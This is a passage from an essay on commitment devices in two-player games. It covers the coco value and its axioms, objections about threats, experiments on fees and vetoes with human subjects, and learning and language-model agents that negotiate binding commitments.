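Without an agreement, both go to the beach, where Alice gets 100 and Bob gets 50. The total would be larger if Bob went to the airport, but he would lose 10 by going there, so he too needs compensation before he commits.

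The team game is worth 120 to each player. In the advantage game, both choose the beach, which is worth 25 to Alice and −25 to Bob. The coco value is therefore 120 + 25 = 145 for Alice and 120 − 25 = 95 for Bob. To reach it, Alice goes to the beach and Bob goes to the airport, which gives them 200 and 40, and Alice then pays Bob 55.

Kalai and Kalai explain Alice's payment of 55 as the difference between two opposite payments. Alice would pay Bob 80 to bring both players to 120, and Bob would pay her 25, the size of her advantage, for agreeing to an equal split. Comparing the deal with both going to the beach gives the same answer. The total rises from 150 to 240, and each player gets half of the extra 90 on top of what they would get at the beach, which is 100 for Alice and 50 for Bob. One commenter on the post thought the payment should be 25, but that is only Alice's advantage, and paying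 it would leave her with 175 and Bob with 65.

In the skewed prisoner's dilemma, the coco value is 10 for each player, which requires badger to pay 8. In the wrestling example, the stronger wrestler gets $1,150 and the weaker one gets $350, which requires a payment of $400. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each player's coco value is 2, and nobody pays anything.

### Why this division?

*Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) traces the coco value to a bargaining model that John Nash published in 1953, one of the value's several earlier sources. In that model, each player first names a threat to carry out if the talks fail. The players then maximize their total payoff and split the gain over the threatened outcome equally. Raising both players' threatened payoffs by 1 leaves their final payoffs the same, so only the difference between the threatened payoffs matters. Alice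 therefore chooses her threat to maximize A − B and Bob chooses his to minimize it, which is the advantage game.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, give a second justification. They show that the coco value is the only division that satisfies five axioms:

1. The players' values add up to the largest total in the game.
2. Adding a constant to one player's payoff in every cell adds the same constant to that player's value.
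3. A player who gets more than the other in every cell also gets the larger value.
4. A new action that only reproduces a random mixture of old ones changes nothing.
5. A new action never lowers the value of the player who has it.

The proof begins by shifting the payoffs so that both coco values are 0. Alice then has a strategy that gives her at least as much as Bob, whatever he does. Taking away her other strategies can't help her, by the fifth axiom, and even then the third axiom gives her at least as much as Bob. Since the values add up to 0, she must get at least 0. The same argument works for Bob, so both get exactly 0. (Taking away strategies might shrink the total, so the proof first gives Bob an extra action that pays both players 0.)

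The third axiom rules out unequal splits. Kalai and Kalai note that an arbitrator might have reasons to give one player more than half of the total before adjusting for the advantage game, but they leave a full theory of such divisions for later work.

### What the players have to observe

When both players know the full payoff table, they can reach the coco value with a contract that binds only payments. In the skewed game, if they agree to split their total equally, each gets 10 if both cooperate, 6 if only one does and 4 if neither does, so C is dominant for both. A payment of 8 to Alice is enough under this contract, whereas the fee Bob promised had to be at least 10, because she would also owe him 6 if she defected while he cooperated. The contract takes effect only if both players accept it, so, unlike Jackson and Wilkie's players, neither can undo it with further promises.

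Private information makes this harder. In one version of the hot-dog game, the beach has 200 customers if it is sunny and none if it is cloudy, and the two are equally likely. If neither vendor knows the weather, the values are the same as before, 145 for Alice and 95 for Bob. If only Bob has a perfect forecast, his value rises to 115 and Alice's doesn't change. If only Alice has one, hers rises to 175 and Bob's falls to 85. For games like these, the Kalais add a sixth axiom, under which a player's own extra information never lowers that player's value.

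If the players sign before either learns anything, they only need to observe the profits they actually make. They split those equally and add a fixed payment worked out in advance. If they sign after one of them has seen a forecast, the payment has to depend on what their fallback choices *would* have earned, so they must be able to reconstruct the whole table afterwards. They can do that here once they know the weather. Kalai and Kalai call this requirement quite demanding, because it rules out cases where nobody can check how hard someone worked.

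The wrestlers can agree on a transfer without estimating the odds, even if neither knows them and each woke up feeling especially strong. They can agree to fight in private before the show, and that after the show the winner of the private fight will end up with $1,250 and the loser with $250. The stronger wrestler, who has a 90% chance of winning, then expects 0.9 × 1,250 + 0.1 × 250 = $1,150, which is his coco value.

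### Paying people not to carry out threats

Suppose Alice can water a lawn or leave it dry. Watering it is worth 1 to her and 5 to her neighbour Bob, and leaving it dry is worth 0 to both. She would water it without being paid. But the coco value gives each of them 3, so Bob has to pay her 2, because leaving the lawn dry would hurt him more than her.

Bob could reasonably refuse to talk and wait for Alice to water the lawn. Kalai and Kalai answer that Alice could walk away first, leaving her gardener with irrevocable instructions to water the lawn only if Bob pays 4. Each player therefore has a commitment that would bring them 5, and an arbitrator has to balance the two. They also worry that if both neighbours had sprinklers and Bob did better when his broke, each would want to break their own sprinkler first. They concede that it may seem unfair for Alice to charge Bob if she owns the lawn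 and he merely enjoys looking at it.

Diffractor makes a more serious version of this objection in the LessWrong post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*. Suppose one player gains a new way to hurt the other, which costs nothing to use and which the other would pay $1,000 to avoid. The coco value then awards the first player $500 for not using it. Players who expect to divide their gains this way have a reason to invent worse and worse threats, even if nobody carries one out.

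Diffractor blames the fifth axiom, which says that gaining a new action never lowers a player's value. In Chicken, a driver whose car has no steering wheel can only go straight, so any sensible opponent swerves. If the driver gets a steering wheel, the opponent will demand that they take turns swerving. The Kalais accept that the axiom fails when players don't cooperate, but think an arbitrator should not punish people for having more options.

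The proposed alternative is to split the gains over a fallback that is an equilibrium, so each player would want to carry out its part if the talks failed. In the lawn game, Alice would then water the lawn without payment. The skewed prisoner's dilemma and the hot-dog game don't help us choose between the proposals, because the threats in those games, defecting and going to the beach, are what the players would do anyway. The main problem with the alternative is that many games have several equilibria, and it isn't clear which should be the fallback. Diffractor presents the alternative as a possible way forward rather than a solution.

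A commenter also questioned the idea that a threat doesn't count if it works only because the other player will give in. An updateless agent may have good reason to sincerely commit to a harsh fallback as part of its policy.

The coco value discounts threats that are expensive to carry out. In an example from Kalai and Kalai, each player gets 2 if Alice behaves well, but she can reduce Bob's payoff to 0. If this costs her nothing, the coco value is 3 for her and 1 for him. If it costs her at least as much as it costs him, they get 2 each, so she gains nothing from the threat. Kohlberg and Neyman consider this sensitivity to cost the coco value's main advantage over an older solution by Lloyd Shapley. They also use the coco value to estimate what a public official's power to grant building permits is worth, in a paper that lists bribery as a keyword. This suggests reading the coco value as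 an estimate of what a bargaining position is worth, which may be quite different from a fair share.

### Players who can't pay each other

The coco value depends heavily on transferable utility. Kalai and Kalai point out that this assumption excludes many joint ventures and insurance contracts, in which one side minds risk more than the other. Several classic bargaining solutions, including Nash's, give the same result as the coco value when players can pay each other at a fixed rate, but they differ from one another when players can't.

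Even players who can pay each other may lie about what the money is worth to them. A commenter on badger's post imagined a player who claims to like gifts less than earnings. In the skewed game, suppose Alice says that each unit she receives from Bob is worth only half a unit to her. If they split the reported gains over mutual defection equally, Bob has to pay her about 10.7 instead of 8. badger agreed that transferable utility is a big assumption, but was resigned to it because most positive results about designing rules for self-interested players rely on it.

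If the players can't pay each other, they may be able to use a lottery. In the skewed game, they could commit to a joint draw between (C,C), which favours Bob, and (D,C), which favours Alice. If the draw picks (C,C) with probability 3/7, each player averages about 7.7. This is well above 4 but below the 10 each could get with a payment, because the total payoff at (D,C) is only 12. Randomizing independently is worse. In the commenter's plan, Alice cooperates 45% of the time and Bob 70%, which gives them averages of 5.91 and 7.95. A joint draw that gave Alice the same 5.91 would give Bob almost 11.

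The hot-dog vendors would lose less. If they tossed a coin each day to decide who got the beach, Alice would average 140 and Bob 70, compared with 145 and 95 under the coco value.

Players can use a lottery instead of a payment, without lowering their total payoff, if they can draw between outcomes that both have the largest total, one giving Alice at least her agreed share and the other at most that share. Kohlberg and Neyman mention that this is always possible when there is a single prize and each player's payoff is the chance of winning it. The players can then shift chances from one to the other without reducing the total.

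Two neighbours who both have working sprinklers can also reach the coco value without a payment. Whoever waters the lawn gets 1 and the other gets 5, so tossing a coin to decide who waters gives each an average of 3, which is the coco value. A payment of 2 to the neighbour who waters would also leave each with 3, but someone might have to enforce it. The coin toss needs no enforcement, because the loser gets 1 by watering the lawn and 0 by refusing.

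## What people and learning agents do with each kind of commitment

So far Alice and Bob have worked out their best responses correctly and cared only about their own payoffs. Real people don't reliably do either, and learning agents have to find good responses by trial and error. Most of the experiments below concern payments, and none compares, under equal conditions, a binding payment with a binding commitment to act, though some come close.

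### Fees in both directions

Andreoni and Varian (1999), in *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, tested the compensation mechanism, in which each player can make a binding offer to pay the other for cooperating. The game was slightly lopsided:

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 6, 7 | 0, 11 |
| Player 1 plays D | 9, 0 | 3, 4 |

Player 1 gains 3 by defecting against a cooperator, so player 2 has to offer at least 3. Player 2 gains 4, so player 1 has to offer at least 4. At exactly those amounts, both players are indifferent between C and D whatever the other does. Charness and colleagues note that if offers have to be whole numbers, there is a second equilibrium in which each player offers 1 more, which makes cooperation strictly dominant.

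The subjects played the ordinary dilemma for 15 rounds with randomly chosen partners, then 25 rounds with offers. Cooperation nearly doubled, from 26% to about 50%, but theory predicts 100%. According to *Approval Mechanism to Solve Prisoner's Dilemma* (Saijo, Masuda and Yamakawa, 2018), about a third of the subjects still had trouble reaching the predicted equilibrium after 20 rounds of practice.

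Experience alone seems unlikely to explain the rise, even though everyone played the ordinary game first, because experience tends to reduce cooperation. In the ordinary dilemma that Saijo and colleagues ran as a control, cooperation fell from 11% in the first five rounds to 6% in the last five.

Charness and colleagues avoided the problem by using separate groups. They recruited 144 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, favouring those with high grades or a major in mathematics or science. For each of three games, 32 students could make offers and 16 couldn't. Everyone played 25 rounds, with partners drawn from a group of four.

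| Game | Both cooperate | Only row cooperates | Only column cooperates | Both defect | Cooperation without offers | Cooperation with offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, 52 | 8, 60 | 52, 8 | 28, 24 | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| 2 | 32, 52 | 4, 60 | 40, 8 | 20, 24 | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| 3 | 44, 36 | 8, 44 | 52, 0 | 32, 28 | 10.8% | 42.9% |

These games are harder than Andreoni and Varian's in one respect, because the players still have to trust each other to cooperate even after they offer fees. In Game 1, the row player gains 12 by defecting against a cooperator but loses 20 by cooperating with a defector. A fee of 16 is therefore large enough to remove the temptation to defect against a cooperator, but too small to make it worthwhile to cooperate with a defector. With fees in the range that theory predicts, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria once the offers are made.

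### Which fees worked best

About 68% of the pairs of offers the students made were large enough for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium. Cooperation was lowest when the offers were too small for this. It was 10 to 25 percentage points higher when they were just large enough, so that at least one player was indifferent, and another 18 to 38 points higher when both players stood to gain by cooperating.

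Many people evidently don't cooperate when they would earn the same by defecting, so in the standard game Alice and Bob would be wise to promise 2.5 instead of 2.

The balance between the two fees mattered too. Among the offers consistent with cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, Charness and colleagues compared those that were equal with those that narrowed or widened the gap between the players' final payoffs. The figures show how often both players cooperated:

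| Game | Equal fees | Fees that narrowed the gap | Fees that widened the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 52% | 40% |
| 2 | 67% | 61% | 47% |
| 3 | 35% | 32% | 23% |

Equal fees cancel when both players cooperate, so they don't change the payoff gap in an unequal game. In a regression, fees that narrowed the gap made a player more likely to cooperate only if that player gained from the narrowing, which suggests that the students did not mainly want equal payoffs. Students also cooperated more when their partner offered them more, but the amount they had offered to pay had no detectable effect.

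The fix suggested on LessWrong, a pair of fees that cancel out, works rather well for people as long as something enforces it.

Saijo and colleagues provide a closer look at how people break ties. In their version of the dilemma, each player has $10 and can contribute all of it or nothing. Every contribution grows by 40%, and the players share the result equally:

| | Player 2 contributes | Player 2 keeps the money |
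|---|---|---|
| Player 1 contributes | 14, 14 | 7, 17 |
| Player 1 keeps the money | 17, 7 | 10, 10 |

The smallest fee that removes the temptation is 3. When both players offered 3, both were indifferent between contributing and keeping the money, yet both contributed in 48 of 53 pairs. When both offered 4, both contributed in 135 pairs. Cooperation often failed when one player offered 3 and the other offered 4. Both contributed in 58 of these pairs, but in 83 the player who was offered 3 kept the money while the other contributed.

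That player would end up with 13 either way. The partner, who had made the smaller offer, would get 15 if both contributed and 11 otherwise. By keeping the money, the player could therefore deny the less generous partner 4 at no cost. Charness and colleagues compare offers like this to an offer of nothing in the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. If this explanation is right, people dislike being indifferent only when the other player comes out ahead.

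These experiments don't test Jackson and Wilkie's objection to mutual promises, because the players could pay only for the other player's cooperation. The games were also more favorable to cooperation than the standard game, where R + P is smaller than T + S. When both players' payoffs are added together, R + P equals T + S in the games of Andreoni and Varian and of Saijo and colleagues, and is larger in all three games of Charness and colleagues. Theory would therefore allow mutual cooperation in all of these games even if promises were unrestricted.

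### Fees compared with a veto

Saijo and colleagues also tested a mechanism that works on actions instead of payments. Each player chooses, sees the other's choice, and then approves or rejects it. If both approve, the choices stand. If either rejects, both players get the payoff from mutual defection.

In the standard game, if Alice cooperates and Bob defects, she can reject his choice and get 0 instead of −1. If they both cooperate, rejecting would lower her payoff by 2. Bob can therefore expect 2 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, the same as if Alice had bound herself to match his action.

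Saijo and colleagues ran seven sessions at Osaka University with 20 people in each. Three sessions used the veto, three used fees and one used the ordinary dilemma. Everyone played 19 rounds, each with a different partner.

| | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation over all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | 63.3% | 75.2% |
| Veto | 90% | 93.2% |

In the ordinary dilemma, the overall cooperation rate was 7.9%, and none of the 190 pairs reached mutual cooperation. The veto figures count cooperation only if it survived the approval stage, so the difference isn't due to counting cooperation too generously. With the veto, both players contributed and approved in 531 of 570 pairs. In another 32, one player kept the money and the other, who had contributed, rejected that choice.

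The veto's advantage was clear in each of the first 11 rounds, mostly faded in rounds 12 to 17, and returned in the last two. Saijo and colleagues suspect that fees are harder to think through. A player with a veto has to consider only four situations, one for each pair of choices, while a player who can offer fees has to work out the consequences of many possible pairs of offers.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to a fair comparison among people, because the game, the subject pool and the number of rounds were the same. But a veto isn't quite a commitment to act, because nobody in the veto sessions bound themselves to anything before play. Players who rejected a defection did so because it was in their interest at the time.

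A veto also requires more of an enforcer than a fee does, because someone has to be able to undo both players' actions. This is easy when cooperating means contributing money that can be returned. Saijo and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism may need monitoring and enforcement, since a player might otherwise promise to cooperate, win approval and then defect.

The two systems also differ in risk. A player who contributes under the veto can always get back to 10, but one who contributes under the fee system after being offered only 2 ends up with 9 if the other player keeps the money. The 18-point gap could therefore come from the veto's simplicity, its protection against loss, or something about controlling actions. To separate these explanations, an experiment could give players a single fee of 4 to accept or decline, making fees as simple as the veto. If the gap disappeared, simplicity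 would be the likely explanation.

There is some evidence that vetoes also work in other games. Masuda, Okano and Saijo tested a modified approval mechanism in a two-person game where players choose how much to contribute to a public good, and contributions averaged 94.9%. Saijo and colleagues also mention an experiment by Saijo and Shen in which a veto worked well in an asymmetric dilemma and fees didn't. But fees succeeded in the asymmetric games of Charness and colleagues, so the details of the game probably matter a good deal.

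### Buying off one player

Alice's one-sided fee of a little more than 1 leaves her almost all the gain. An experiment on conflict suggests that Bob might not accept this.

Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, had pairs of students compete for a prize of 60. Both players spent money they could not get back, and each player's chance of winning equaled their share of the total spending. In equilibrium, each player spends 15 and has an expected profit of 30 − 15 = 15, so the contest wastes half the prize.

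In one treatment, a player chosen as the proposer could first offer the other player, the responder, money to stay out of the contest. A responder who accepted got the money and gave up the prize. Since a responder can expect only 15 from the contest, theory predicts that the proposer will offer 15 and the responder will accept, leaving the proposer with 45.

The experiment had 104 participants, all students at a private American university. Each played 30 rounds of a single treatment with randomly changing partners, and those in treatments with offers swapped roles halfway through. Without offers, players spent 29.3 each on average, almost twice the predicted amount, and each pair kept only 1.4 of the 60. With binding offers, each pair kept 42.8, and avoided contests accounted for 87% of the improvement.

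But responders refused 32.5% of the binding offers. The refused offers averaged 23.3, well above the predicted 15, even though players in this treatment who fought earned only about 3.5 on average. Responders accepted 17% of offers between 0 and 20, 69% of those between 20 and 40, and all of those between 40 and 60.

Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that some people enjoy winning for its own sake, and that others resent a proposer who uses a randomly assigned role to take most of the prize. Students who made low offers as proposers tended to refuse more offers as responders, which fits the idea that some people prefer to fight.

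Proposers seem to have anticipated this, because they offered 26.2 on average. They earned about 23 per round and responders about 20, calculated from the averages for accepted offers and for contests, compared with the predicted 45 and 15. Being able to make a binding payment was still valuable, but proposers lost most of their expected advantage.

If Bob is like these responders, the one-sided fee looks less attractive in the standard game. The average offer in the experiment would have given the responder about 44% of the prize. When Alice defects and Bob cooperates, they have 3 to divide, so the same share would give Bob 1.3 and leave Alice with 1.7, less than the 2 she would get by binding herself to match his action. This is only a rough extrapolation, and she can use the matching rule only if she sees his action first. Still, the ranking of the two commitments depends on Bob accepting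 any offer that leaves him slightly better off, which many people would not do.

Bracht (2010) found something similar in a modified trust game. In the usual trust game, an investor decides whether to hand money to an allocator. The money grows, and the allocator decides how much to return. Bracht let the allocator offer to pay the investor for cooperating. When an efficient outcome was possible, the players reached one two thirds of the time. Concerns about fairness hindered them here too, as did motivation crowding out, where paying people for something weakens their other reasons for doing it.

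### Promises that nobody enforces

Kimbrough and Sheremeta's third treatment made the agreement non-binding, so a responder could accept the money and still enter the contest. Theory predicts that every responder would do this, so no proposer would offer anything.

Proposers nevertheless made a positive offer 68.5% of the time. Offers averaged 11 over all rounds, including those with no offer. Pairs avoided the contest 14% of the time, and each pair kept 18.7 on average, compared with 1.4 without offers. Only 39% of this improvement came from avoided contests. The rest came from players spending less in the contests that took place, an average of 24 each instead of 29.3.

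The offers may have worked as signals of goodwill. Both players spent less on average when the responder took some money and fought anyway than when the responder turned down a positive offer. Proposers spent 24.9 in the first case and 26.8 in the second, while responders spent 22.9 and 28.6. Responders turned down 43 of 370 positive offers, although they could have taken the money and fought.

The two treatments in this experiment differed in whether accepting the money bound the responder's action. In both, the proposer paid if the responder accepted. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people keep promises to pay, but some evidence about how much a payment achieves when the recipient's action is not bound. Pairs avoided the contest 68% of the time when the action was bound and 14% when it wasn't. Binding the action wasn't solely responsible for the difference,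 because proposers also offered much more when they knew that acceptance would bind the responder.

In the non-binding treatment, at most about a quarter of the responders who accepted money then stayed out of the contest. That share is low, but the textbook prediction is zero.

Casari and Cason (2007) studied the reverse case, an unenforced promise to pay. Two partners both had to work hard to produce a joint surplus, and one of them, the strong partner, controlled how it was divided. In one treatment, the strong partner could offer the weak one a bonus but was free not to pay it. The offer doubled the rate at which both partners worked hard, compared with a baseline without promises, although in theory it should have had no effect.

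People therefore respond to unenforced promises of both kinds, even though backward induction left Alice and Bob in mutual defection. We can't tell from the two experiments which kind people keep more often, because one involved a contest and the other a partnership. The responder in the contest had taken money from a rival, while the strong partner owed a bonus to somebody who might already have worked for it.

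Locey and colleagues (2012) studied commitments to act more directly by letting players lock in their next five choices. This lock is closer to binding cooperation outright than to the matching rule, because a player's locked choices don't depend on what anyone else does during those five turns. It can't be used to judge how well people would do with conditional commitments.

### Agents that learn to make commitments

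Researchers have also given both kinds of commitment to artificial agents trained by reinforcement learning, which try out actions and gradually do more of whatever brings them the most reward. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* describes two earlier lines of work. Hughes and colleagues let agents agree on contracts that specified their joint actions, and this improved outcomes. Christoffersen and colleagues formalized contracts that could include payments.

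The paper favours transfers of reward because contracts about actions can be harder to specify and enforce. In the standard game, such a contract needs only one line. But in a game with many possible situations, an agent may have to write down which contracts it would accept for every combination of actions in every situation, which can take a lot of work.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by having agents commit to one step at a time. Each agent first proposes an action for itself. The agents then see all the proposals and decide whether to commit to them. If everyone commits, they carry out the proposed actions; otherwise, they all choose freely.

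In the standard game, this protocol works like the contract that takes effect only if both players sign. If Bob proposes to defect while Alice proposes to cooperate, she can decline, and they will probably both defect. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma with this protocol. Unlike programs that read each other, the agents don't have to disclose how they make decisions.

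An equilibrium isn't much use if the agents never find it, so Zhu and colleagues also designed a learning method for the protocol, in which each agent considers how its proposal affects the chance that the others will commit. Suppose Alice is still learning, and commits 90% of the time if both have proposed C and 30% of the time if Bob has proposed D. If Bob always commits, and they both defect whenever she declines, proposing C brings him 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average and proposing D brings him 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. If he ignored his influence on her and assumed that she would commit 60% of the time either way, he would expect 1.2 from C and 2.4 from D, and would wrongly learn to propose D.

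Agents with this method learned faster and earned more than several alternatives, including agents that could use contracts to transfer rewards. Some or all of this advantage could come from the learning method rather than from committing to actions instead of payments, because Zhu and colleagues changed both. Their own agents used the actual policies of the other agents, or estimates of them, when deciding how to adjust their behaviour, while the agents with payment contracts treated the others as part of the environment. A fairer test would give agents with payment contracts the same ability to anticipate how others will respond to their offers.

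Zhu and colleagues also object that changing agents' rewards to include payments may not be feasible in practice. Contracts on actions draw a similar complaint, that controlling agents' actions may not be feasible. Which is more practical depends on whether the system gives someone control over the agents' rewards or over their actions.

Language models don't have to learn a game from scratch, since they can read its rules and discuss them. The *CoopEval* benchmark (2026) places language-model agents in social dilemmas and offers them four kinds of help. Two of these rely on future rounds. In one, the same players meet repeatedly without knowing when the game will end. In the other, players change partners at random every round but can see information about their new partners' past behavior.

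The other two roughly match the contrast between payments and actions. A contract commits players to share some of what they gain when another player takes a costly cooperative action. A mediator chooses actions according to a full plan that the players know in advance. In both cases, each agent proposes a contract or mediator it has designed. The agents then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the winning proposal takes effect.

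This design treats the two mechanisms more evenly than the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, because the agents have to write and choose their own rules in both. But the rules may not be equally hard to write. In the standard game, a good mediator could cooperate for both players if both hand over their choices, and defect for a player who does so alone, which doesn't require getting any number right. A good contract has to set a payment of at least 2 and make it due even when the payer has defected.
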